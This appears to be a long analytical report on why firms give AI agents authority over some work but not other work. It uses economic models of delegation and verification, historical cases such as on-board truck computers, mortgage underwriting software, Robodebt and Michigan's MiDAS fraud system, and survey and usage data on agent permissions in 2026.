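If errors do not spread (β = 0), the firm should review everything when harm (H) exceeds the review cost (R), and nothing when harm is lower. If errors do spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is (R−H)/(2βH), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5, that share is 78% when harm is 0.3 of the review cost, 8% when it is 0.8, and zero once harm exceeds the review cost. According to the book, nobody has estimated these parameters for a real deployment. The formula can show why approval should depend on harm rather than convenience, but a finance department cannot yet use it to set a limit.

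Another difficulty is that the person who decides how much to delegate may not bear the resulting losses. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the output. In the default setting, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI system at 65%. Suppose the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worth her time, and doing the task herself takes 2.5 units of effort. Success is worth 14 units more to her than failure, so she loses 1.4 units from the 10-point drop in the success rate. She delegates because that is less than the effort she saves. For her employer, success is worth 26 units more than failure, so it loses 2.6 units from the same drop and gains only 0.75 from her lighter workload.

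No one in this example is lazy or mistaken about the AI system. Huang and colleagues also show that the worker's choice can change abruptly. Her benefit is proportional to the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best by delegating either all of them or none. A small improvement in her ability to check can move her from one to the other. So if better records make errors easier to spot, a modest clean-up of the data could cause a sudden jump in delegation.

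### What agents can do and what people can check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a related comparison for the whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They assign each task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and the stock of available knowledge grow. The cost to verify is:

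cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was good. It is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a start-up investment. It counts as a cost because someone remains responsible for the outcome in the meantime. Experience reduces this cost because an expert can often foresee a bad result.

A task is cheap for agents if the cost to automate is below the human wage, and the share of such tasks is called "agent measurability". "Human measurability" is the share of tasks that people can verify for less than a verification budget, the most that anyone is willing to pay for the check. The difference between the two shares is the "measurability gap". Together the two thresholds produce four regimes, to which the table adds examples from purchasing:

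| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap for agents | Safe industrial zone: matching an invoice to an order | Runaway risk zone: choosing a supplier for a ten-year contract |
| Expensive for agents | Human artisan zone: unpacking and counting 40 pumps | Pure tacit zone: keeping a key supplier's goodwill |

The size of the gap can understate the risk. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60 of 100 tasks and people can cheaply verify 50, but only 35 tasks are in both groups. The gap is 10 percentage points, yet agents can cheaply do 25 tasks that people can't cheaply verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and identify tasks like these as the source of the danger.

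In this model, records help mainly by shortening the feedback delay. Audited traces of an agent's steps and archives of past outcomes help people find out quickly whether something went wrong, which can move a task from the runaway risk zone to the safe one. In the bank details example, several weeks might pass before the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. A log of the change does little to shorten that delay, but a telephone call reduces it to minutes.

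But a firm's data also lowers the cost to automate, and it may do so sooner. Ten years of purchasing records could be enough for an agent to imitate how buyers choose suppliers, even if the records don't show which choices were good. In that case, digitising the work would move it into the runaway risk zone. The firm might still deploy the agent. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms have reason to deploy agents without checks whenever their own expected losses are smaller than the cost of checking, especially if other people bear part of the harm. Agents may therefore gain authority over work where people can't supervise them.

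Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation gradually reduces the supply of people who can verify work. People gain experience by doing ordinary work, and that experience fades over time. In the simplified model, experience settles at a level equal to the time spent on real work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If there is no simulated practice and agents take on half of the ordinary work, experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles. They call this the "missing junior loop". An accounts payable clerk, for example, may learn what a suspicious invoice looks like by handling thousands of normal ones. In a second process, the "codifier's curse", each correction that experienced people make to an agent's work becomes data that helps automate the next case.

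The mechanism is plausible, but its strength is uncertain. The paper cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That decline is consistent with fewer people learning the work, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check the work. The doubling also assumes that wages stay the same. Elsewhere the paper assumes that experts' pay rises faster than their experience. Under that assumption, a more experienced checker costs more per check, so a loss of experience would lower the calculated cost instead of raising it.

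Firms might try to avoid the problem by having AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues expect this to seem more effective than it is, because a checker built in the same way as the agent is likely to miss the same errors. The firm would then use too high a detection rate in the net-gain formula. If it believed it caught 90% of the errors in its invoices but really caught 30%, it would calculate a missed-error cost of €0.60 per invoice when the actual cost was €4.20.

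### Rival explanations

Firms may also delegate some tasks before others because those tasks are more routine. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, define a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They predicted that as computers became cheaper, industries with a lot of routine work would invest in them most, and that people would move towards non-routine work. US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted these predictions. The shift away from routine work was small in the 1960s, accelerated in each later decade, and was concentrated in industries that were computerising rapidly.

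For the pumps, this theory predicts that software takes over the three-way match while people still resolve the €420 difference. Autor and colleagues list "responding to discrepancies" among the tasks for which computers increase demand. The legibility account, by contrast, implies that an agent could also resolve discrepancies if it could read the contract and the emails about the price. The routine account fits AI agents poorly because it assumed that programmers had to write out the rules. Its examples of non-routine tasks included reading handwriting on a cheque and driving through city traffic, and software now does both. The routine account may still explain some decisions about authority, since a manager can read an explicit rule before agreeing to it.

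According to a second theory, AI progresses fastest where results are easy to verify. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that older software easily automates what people can specify, while neural networks easily automate what people can verify. This is because of how developers train the models. Karpathy explains that a system can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for good ones (quoted in Willison, 2025). Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that help: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checks, the ability to check many solutions at once, a close match between the check and real quality, and a way to rank solutions by quality.

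Ease of verification overlaps with legibility, because people often use records to check work. But the verification theory predicts progress even on tasks with no organisational records, such as puzzles. It also predicts that tasks should become automatable in a similar order from firm to firm, since developers train the models outside the firms. If legibility matters, two firms that use the same model for the same task should delegate different amounts when one has better records. Even a complete record doesn't help where people disagree about the right answer, as two managers might about whether to approve leave in the week before an audit.

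Wei's law concerns what AI can learn to do, but an employer may still withhold permission. *Intelligent AI Delegation* connects ability and permission through "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a task may be delegated only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and must otherwise be split into smaller parts. For example, an agent might prepare a change of bank details and look up the supplier's known telephone number, while a person makes the call. Catalini and colleagues also argue that the work at risk is measurable work rather than routine work. Catalini, Wu and Zhang (2025) had already made this argument to managers in *What Gets Measured, AI Will Automate*. Unlike Wei's law, the model from Catalini and colleagues predicts that firms will also delegate work they cannot afford to check.

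The third theory is that firms delegate whatever is worth the most to them. Anthropic's data give it some support. Computer and mathematical tasks cost customers over 50% more than sales tasks, yet they dominated usage. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with only 0.29% less use. Anthropic concluded that model capability and economic value mattered more than price. The invoice example is consistent with that conclusion, since making the agent 10% cheaper would raise the gain only from €4.72 to €4.75. However, Anthropic did not measure economic value directly, and a firm can use a model without giving it authority to act.

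If value drives delegation, firms should start with expensive or frequent work even when its records are poor, and pay to improve them. If better records saved €3.78 per invoice, they would be worth €37,800 a year to a firm with 10,000 invoices a year, but only €1,890 to one with 500. Good records may therefore be partly a result of a task's value rather than an independent cause of delegation. The firms and departments with the most transactions had the strongest reasons to digitise their records long before AI agents existed.

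Invoice processing is a poor test of the theories because it is well recorded, mostly routine, fairly easy to verify and frequent. Figures on where firms use agents in 2026 will have the same problem if they only show that finance departments are ahead. A better test would keep the task the same and vary the records, as economists did when trucking firms installed computers in some of their trucks.

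## What earlier monitoring and automation show

In 1987 almost no American trucks carried on-board computers. By 1992 about a fifth did, and firms could check from hundreds of miles away how a driver had treated a truck. The driving stayed much the same, so economists could observe how better records affected the division of authority.

### Computers in trucks

A trucking firm could put an employee in one of its own trucks or hire a driver who owned his truck. Before the computers, the firm knew little about a trip beyond whether the truck had arrived on time. An employee could drive fast, which wears out the truck, and spend the time he saved with friends. An owner-driver paid for the wear himself, so he had a reason to drive steadily. But dispatchers, who match trucks to loads, often look for a return load while the truck is already on the road, and an owner-driver who disliked the one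 they found could refuse it and drive away.

The computers came in two kinds. Trip recorders cost about $500 and stored data such as speed and fuel use, which the firm read when the truck returned. Systems costing $3,000 to $4,000 could also send the truck's location to the dispatcher in real time and carry short text messages.

Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, used US Census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. In the later survey, a truck with a computer had a 96% chance of being driven by an employee rather than its owner, against 85% for a similar truck without one. This gap alone is weak evidence that computers changed ownership, since firms may have put them in trucks that employees already drove. Baker and Hubbard therefore divided the industry into 3,676 narrow segments, such as long-distance hauls of refrigerated food by trucks based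 in California, and tested whether ownership had changed most in the segments that adopted the most computers.

The share of trucks owned by their drivers fell from 14.6% to 10.1% over five years, and Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall to on-board computers. The link between the computers and the fall in driver ownership was strongest on hauls of over 200 miles, where drivers have the most room to speed and then rest. On long hauls, trucks with trip recorders went 0.29 miles further per gallon than trucks without them if an employee drove, but only 0.13 miles further if the owner did. Better maintenance could help both groups equally, so the difference suggests that employees drove more carefully once the firm could check.

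The ownership result depends on the statistical model. In a simpler linear model that includes every segment, the effect is small and indistinguishable from zero. Baker and Hubbard attribute this to the nearly half of segments that had no owner-drivers in either year, where ownership could not fall. The explanation is reasonable, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Whether the drivers gained or lost authority depends on the decision. Records made delegation easier in that firms became more willing to entrust an expensive truck to someone with no stake in its value, and an AI agent has no such stake either. But an employee has much less power than an owner to turn down a load, so decisions about where the truck went next moved from drivers to dispatchers.

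Hubbard (2000), in *The Demand for Monitoring Technologies*, inferred more generally from which trucks had computers that monitoring raises the returns to delegation when decisions about the use of resources are routine, and lowers them when they are not. His earlier working paper, Hubbard (1998), *Why Are Process Monitoring Technologies Valuable?*, suggests that this is because the same data make it easier for a distant manager to supervise subordinates and to allocate the firm's resources. If the decision is routine, the manager can leave it to the driver and check the record later. If it depends on where the other trucks are, a dispatcher who can see them all may decide better than any driver. Hubbard did not observe the decisions themselves.

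*Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, a companion study by Baker and Hubbard (2003), examined whether companies shipping goods used their own trucks or hired an outside carrier. The computers' monitoring functions led companies to use their own fleets more, while the location and messaging functions led them to hire outside carriers more. Functions that often came in the same device therefore had opposite effects on who controlled the truck.

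More records therefore don't always lead to more delegation. In the pump purchase, a log of accepted price differences makes it safer to let a clerk accept them alone. But a live view of every contract in the company might persuade head office to take the decision away from the plant. An AI agent could gain authority in either case, by doing the clerk's job under supervision or by doing head office's job with information that no clerk has.

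### Automated mortgage underwriting

The truck computers recorded what people did, but software in other industries was starting to make decisions itself. Mortgage underwriting, the assessment of whether a loan is an acceptable risk, is a well-documented case. In the early 1990s, underwriters mostly did this by hand, generally following the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. When falling interest rates brought a rush of refinancing in 1992 and 1993, loans took an average of two months to close.

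Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both released automated underwriting systems in the mid-1990s. According to *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025), Fannie Mae's system at first applied the existing manual rules, while Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector used new rules derived from statistics on past loans. For most applications, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". An "accept" meant that Freddie Mac considered the loan eligible for purchase, so the software could approve these loans without a human underwriter. A "caution" loan could still qualify, but an underwriter had to assess it.

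Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, compared the software with human judgement on nearly 1,000 loans from an affordable-housing programme. Underwriters had rated the loans by hand in 1993 and 1994, and Freddie Mac had bought them whether the rating was good or bad. Researchers could later run the same applications through Loan Prospector and see which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind. The results for the 1995 version were as follows, with the average delinquency rate set to 1:

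| Software | Human underwriters | Share of loans | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |

When the software and the human raters disagreed, the software was right far more often. The human ratings also appear to have had almost no predictive value in this sample. Loans that people had accepted went wrong at 1.03 times the average rate, and loans they had marked "caution" at 0.96 times.

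Later versions approved more applicants. The 1995 version accepted about 45% of these loans and the 2000 version about 87%. The loans that the 2000 version accepted still had below-average delinquency. Gates and colleagues also ran 2002 applications through successive versions. The acceptance rate for low- and moderate-income households rose from about 52% under the 1995 rules to 83% under the 2002 rules.

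The paper was a draft by Freddie Mac employees about their employer's own product. The sample was small and came from a single programme, and its repayment data end in 2001, well before the housing crash. Still, the comparison with human underwriters is unusually direct, because the loans they had doubted went ahead anyway.

This test was possible because repayment eventually shows whether a lending decision was good. Freddie Mac had the repayment histories of millions of loans and lost money on bad ones, so it could find errors and had a reason to look for them. But Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) warned that the software's recommendations were worthless if an underwriter had entered unverified or fraudulent figures. Riskier applications also remained largely manual. Passmore and Sparks (1997), in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*,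 had expected automation to reduce the cost of processing low-risk applicants, but not necessarily high-risk ones.

Accuracy on individual loans is also a poor guide to the effect on the housing market. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared lenders that adopted the two systems early. Automation cut the time from application to closing by only about two days. The new rules mattered more. Lenders that adopted Loan Prospector made 17% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. House prices rose faster where those lenders had a larger market share, and prices in different places moved more closely together as lenders applied the same standards. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan conclude that new lending technology can contribute to house price booms and tie local markets more closely together by changing the supply of credit in many places at once.

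### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits, also applied a formula to good digital records. Those benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held annual income figures. In earlier data matching, staff had reviewed the file when the two disagreed. Under Robodebt, the responsible agency, Services Australia, calculated the debt from averaged tax-office income if the difference remained unexplained.

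A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $150 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights, and receives the full benefit. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

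| While she was claiming | What happened | With averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,275 |
| Benefit paid | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,525 |

The tax office's total and the agency's payment records are correct, and the woman truthfully reported that she had no earnings. But her entitlement depends on when she earned the money, which the annual total does not show. The formula assumes that she earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, points out on Austaxpolicy that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people without regular full-time work. Students are a clear case, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

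The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide.

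### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan made much the same mistake with quarterly wages. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to work without human oversight. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each week. If someone worked for six weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging her wages over the quarter made it look as if she had been earning while she claimed.

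Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the most widely quoted error rate, 93%. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) explains that this rate comes from a first partial review, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases. The agency later finished reviewing all 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The combined reversal rate was about 70%.

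A great many errors remained even in cases with an investigator. The rate was lower for these cases, but this does not measure how much the investigators helped, since the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to them. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports in an interim count that, in 72% of the reversals among cases with an investigator, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. This is a likely reason the errors remained, because an investigator who accepts the average as evidence has no independent check on it. Weekly wage figures would have provided that check, but the agency found it hard to get them from employers.

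A reversal also did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said in its final statement that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. Employers do not report intent, so even perfect weekly wage data could establish only an overpayment.

Neither system had an equivalent of loan default to reveal its errors. A false debt looks like a genuine one in the database until somebody challenges it, and many people paid or gave up. In the net-gain formula, the chance of catching an error was low, and most of the loss fell on recipients instead of on the agency that chose the method, whereas Freddie Mac would have borne the losses from a bad rule itself.

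### From officials to system designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had already described this kind of administration in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), a study of large Dutch public agencies. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen and decides the case, with some freedom to interpret the rules. In a screen-level bureaucracy, an official still handles the case, but software structures the questions and largely determines the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides, and the remaining staff build and maintain it, manage the process, or answer questions from the public.

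Bovens and Zouridis used student grants and traffic fines as examples. A police officer can let a speeding driver off with a warning, but a roadside camera with an automated link to the vehicle register produces a fine every time. They argued that such a system moves discretion to the designers, lawyers and policy staff who turn legislation into software, because they have to settle everything that the law leaves vague. Officials who deal with the public can no longer favour or mistreat anyone, but they also can't make an exception for a case that the designers did not foresee.

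Robodebt fits this account closely. An official who worked through the woman's file might have asked when she had lost her job. The scheme's designers settled that question for everyone by choosing to average income. The software held the fourth of the five degrees of authority (acting alone within limits), while its designers exercised the fifth (changing the rules) with little scrutiny. Loan Prospector similarly moved discretion from thousands of underwriters to the analysts who built its model. Its rules were secret even from the lenders that used it.

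Bovens and Zouridis therefore saw control over the designers as the main constitutional problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reached a similar view two decades later. It recommended that agencies explain in plain language how automated decisions are made, give people a clear way to seek a review, and publish the underlying rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems.

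### What AI agents change

Averaging was attractive partly because the software could use only numbers in fields. An AI agent can read a payslip, a redundancy letter or a recipient's own explanation, and it could write to an employer to ask for weekly figures. A single letter with the date of her dismissal would be enough to show that the woman's debt was false. An agent might avoid many of the errors in both benefit systems if it had access to such documents, had been told to look for them, and received replies from employers.

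Agents also choose their own steps, so some discretion returns to the individual case, though no official exercises it. Someone had to decide to build averaging into Robodebt. An agent asked to estimate overpayments and given only annual data might divide by 26 without being told to, in some cases and not in others. Publishing the rules would then be less useful, since they might not mention averaging. Whiteford objected to the method in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, and he could do so because the same arithmetic applied to everyone. To find the same fault in an agent's work, a critic would need records of how it handled particular cases.

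Correcting an agent's errors would be harder for the same reason. Once Michigan's agency knew that quarterly averages were unsound, that one flaw explained most of the reversals in the cases it had counted. An agent's errors may have many causes, and reviewers would have to find out which cases each cause affected.

The mortgage comparison suggests a way to test an agent before giving it authority. A finance department could give it last year's invoices with the outcomes hidden, then compare its decisions with the clerks' decisions and with what later turned out to be true. This works only where the facts became known, such as when a supplier admitted an overcharge. Loan Prospector would give the same answer each time it received the same application, but an agent may not. A good result would therefore help estimate the agent's error rate without guaranteeing how it will treat the next invoice.

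## Where agents hold permissions in 2026

In the table of five workflows, code changes, invoice matching and leave requests each score 10 or 11 out of 12. If legibility alone decided where agents gained authority, software, finance and human resources departments would have given them roughly equal authority by 2026. Most published figures show software well ahead, but they mainly measure use, and a department can use agents heavily without letting them change any records.

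### Which work agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from the company's public API, which customers use to build their own agents on Claude. A tool call is a single request by an agent to use a tool, for example to read a file, run a program or send an email. Anthropic could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same job, so it analysed each one separately. Claude read each call along with the customer's instructions and the conversation so far, then classified the kind of work, looked for safeguards and signs of human involvement, and rated the risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10.

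Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls. Anthropic published the full breakdown as a chart, which SMEPilot (2026), a vendor's blog, transcribes as 9.1% for back-office automation, 4.3% for sales and customer management, 4.0% for finance and accounting, and 2.2% for customer service. Ontargetish's *AI agents hit 50% in code, 4% in sales* lists legal work at 0.9%.

Coding therefore leads finance and accounting by about 12 to 1, but the lead depends heavily on the decision to count calls. Anthropic acknowledges that this over-represents work with many calls in a row. Suppose an agent needs 60 calls to fix a bug, because it opens files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again. Another agent needs five to match an invoice, because it fetches the order, delivery receipt, invoice and contract, then records the result. If a firm's agents fixed 100 bugs and matched 100 invoices, they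 would make 6,000 calls for coding and 500 for finance, which is also 12 to 1. With those call counts, Anthropic's percentages would be consistent with roughly equal numbers of coding and finance jobs. The counts are invented, and the real difference in calls per job could be much smaller, but the 12 to 1 ratio clearly doesn't measure how much more work agents do in coding.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a related effect. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic labels as distinct tasks. The mix of tasks also depends on the product. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports that half the use of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, goes to administrative business processes and text-based tasks. Software makes up only a small share of Cowork's use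 because developers use Claude Code instead.

Downloads of agent tools are even more concentrated in software. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published through the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. Software and IT tools made up 67% of these, and packages that mainly contained such tools received 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together had 18% of the tools and 5% of the downloads, while education and human resources had about 1% of the tools.

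A download shows that someone installed a tool, but not whether an agent ever used it. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. On Smithery, a platform that records uses and includes tools hosted elsewhere, IT's share was 80%, compared with 90% in the download data. Downloads also don't show what people do with general-purpose tools. An agent with a browser-control tool could test a website or enter invoices in an accounting program.

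The order changes when researchers count deployed systems. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and focused on those with systems in production or pilot use. Of the 69 systems with a stated field, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with some systems in more than one field. With so few systems, the three shares are effectively tied.

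This is independent evidence that finance is an early adopter, but it comes from an unrepresentative sample. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events at Berkeley and their professional networks. Some of the researchers work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, which may have raised the share for finance. They collected the answers between July and October 2025, so the figures are a year old. The category "finance and banking" also describes an industry as much as a department, so it would include a bank's agent that helps customers, while a manufacturer's agent that matches invoices might count as corporate services.

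*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. McKinsey asked how far each organisation had got with agents in eleven business functions, defining agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. The table shows, by function, the share of organisations that had reached the "scaling" phase, which comes after experiments and pilots. The figures come from IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

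| Business function | Respondents whose organisation is scaling agents there |
|---|---|
| IT | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 11% |
| Software engineering | 10% |
| Service operations | 9% |
| Product or service development | 9% |
| Marketing and sales | 8% |
| Human resources | 7% |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 5% |
| Strategy and corporate finance | 5% |
| Supply chain and inventory | 5% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

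All of these shares are small. A year earlier, no function had exceeded 10%, according to McKinsey (2025). A share of 12% has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the top three functions is unreliable. The table may understate coding. When McKinsey asked about types of AI tool instead of functions, about 20% of respondents said their organisation was scaling software coding agents, twice the share that reported scaling agents in the software engineering function. One likely reason is that people in IT and other departments also write code.

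The 5% for "strategy and corporate finance" is weak evidence about the use of agents for invoices, because corporate finance usually means decisions about raising and investing money, not accounts payable. A respondent whose firm uses an agent to match invoices might have reported it under this heading, under supply chain, or not at all.

Manufacturing comes last, as expected under the legibility claim, since much of the work is physical and its state is often missing from any database. But part of the gap comes from McKinsey's method. McKinsey asked only people whose organisations regularly used AI in the function concerned, then reported the answers as a share of the whole sample. A law firm with no factory therefore lowers the figure for manufacturing. The sample included 230 people from professional services and 158 from financial institutions, but only 105 from advanced manufacturing,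 which covers products such as cars and semiconductors. Leaving out organisations that lack the function would change the finance figure little, because nearly every organisation has finances to manage. Tinkoff and colleagues name the supply chain and the production process as the areas where advanced manufacturers use agents.

### How much agents may do alone

Anthropic classified about 80% of the tool calls as coming from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

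Most agents in the sample therefore seem to work under some limit, but the figures do not show which kind. An agent that can only read invoices has a safeguard, and so does one that can pay them after approval. Anthropic regards its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person who was not steering the agent, such as a user whose message the agent was moderating. The estimate can also miss human involvement, since a customer's staff may review the work later, outside Anthropic's view.

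Counting by call makes irreversible actions look rarer, and coding's share look larger, than counting by job would. If every job took 50 calls and included at most one irreversible action, such as sending an email, then 0.8% of calls would mean that two in five jobs included an action nobody could undo. However, some of the apparent actions may not have happened. Agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, compared with 3.2 for agents that retrieved patients' medical records, but Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades were real.

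Much of the activity in coding involves less authority than its volume suggests. A coding agent typically edits a working copy of a program, and its changes don't reach customers until someone merges them into the official version and releases it. TinyFish's *Commit distance* points out that the code-hosting service GitHub does not, by default, let its own cloud agent merge the changes it proposes. GitHub also requires approval before automated workflows run on the agent's changes, although administrators can turn this off. An agent that makes 60 calls to fix a bug may therefore hold only the second of the five degrees of authority, permission to draft. According to separate research by Anthropic, people usually decide what to build in coding and the agent decides how. An agent can have this wide discretion over method without permission to release anything. Some agents do have more authority,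 and one group of calls in the February study deployed fixes to live web applications.

Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent could read the systems it investigated but not change them, and it wrote bug reports for engineers. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment where automated checks ran before any change reached the real system.

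A limit on the number of steps restricts authority only indirectly, because a single step can be a payment. Still, the interviews suggest that builders often keep agents reliable by restricting what the agents can do. More than half of the surveyed systems served the organisation's own employees. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they deployed internally first because errors there did less harm and experts were available to catch them.

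Tools that let agents act are spreading quickly. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months that Stein studied. The number of tool packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, which is very different from accounts payable. But a firm can install a payment tool and still require a person to approve every payment.

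Forrester's *Building An AI-Ready Finance Function* (2026), which the payments company Airwallex commissioned, comes closest to measuring AI's authority in finance departments. In February and March 2026, Forrester surveyed 1,279 people with influence over financial operations at organisations with 201 to 1,000 employees. On average, AI carried out simple or pre-configured tasks in 63% of core finance workflows and ran 11% autonomously "with minimal human input". The autonomous share ranged only from 8% to 14% across workflows such as accounts payable, treasury and financial planning. Respondents expected the average to reach 16% within a year.

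These numbers probably overstate how far finance departments in general let AI act, because every organisation in the sample already used AI in finance, was testing it or planned to adopt it within a year. They also don't specify the action, so the 11% may include anything from compiling a cash forecast to releasing payments. Forrester's report doesn't state any monetary limits on the AI's actions.

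On this evidence, permission to act alone is still the exception in finance, and much coding work is also done without it. None of these sources shows which field has given agents more authority. Software uses agents more, but that doesn't answer the question, since a bank could have a few agents that pay bills while a software firm has thousands that only write drafts.

### Why coding leads and finance trails

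Coding fits the legibility claim well because it has version control and automated tests. But it fits other explanations equally well, so finance is the more informative case. Finance keeps some of the most detailed records in any firm, yet it is behind marketing in giving agents permissions, which a theory based on records alone would not predict.

Agents' work is harder to check in some fields than in others, which explains part of the gap. Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which an agent gets fast automatic feedback, from compiling the code and running its tests. The builders of an AI agent for insurance, by contrast, learned of its mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Anthropic also suggests that the effort of verifying an agent's output could slow the growth of trust in law, medicine and finance.

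Finance does have one fast check, the three-way match, but conventional software already handles the invoices that pass it. Agents would therefore mostly add value on the exceptions, where the records are thinnest and checking takes the most work. Finance could trail in the use of agents partly because it gave authority to simpler programs long ago. None of the surveys tests this, though it would explain how a department can be both highly automated and slow to adopt agents.

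Programmers also benefit from building the tools they use. A developer can install a coding agent, judge its work from experience and adjust it when it fails. An accounts payable clerk usually needs the IT department's help and permission to connect anything to the accounting system. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that connecting agents to older systems, with their security and compliance requirements, had limited what the agents could do or where the teams could deploy them.

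In the 2025 survey reported in McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*, 24% of respondents in technology companies reported scaling agents in software engineering, compared with no more than 10% across all industries. Programmers at banks and retailers generally use the same kind of version control as those at technology companies, so better records are unlikely to account for the whole difference. Familiarity with AI and the importance of software to the business are more plausible causes. The comparison is rough, though, and some of the difference comes from organisations that have few software engineers.

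Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives further evidence that delegation depends on more than the task. It compares how much decision-making people leave to Claude in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more latitude in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. The average difference was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it arose because people delegated the same tasks more fully. A typical blog post took 13 exchanges in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. Some gap remained when the same model did the work. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the product from that of its users, because people who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate.

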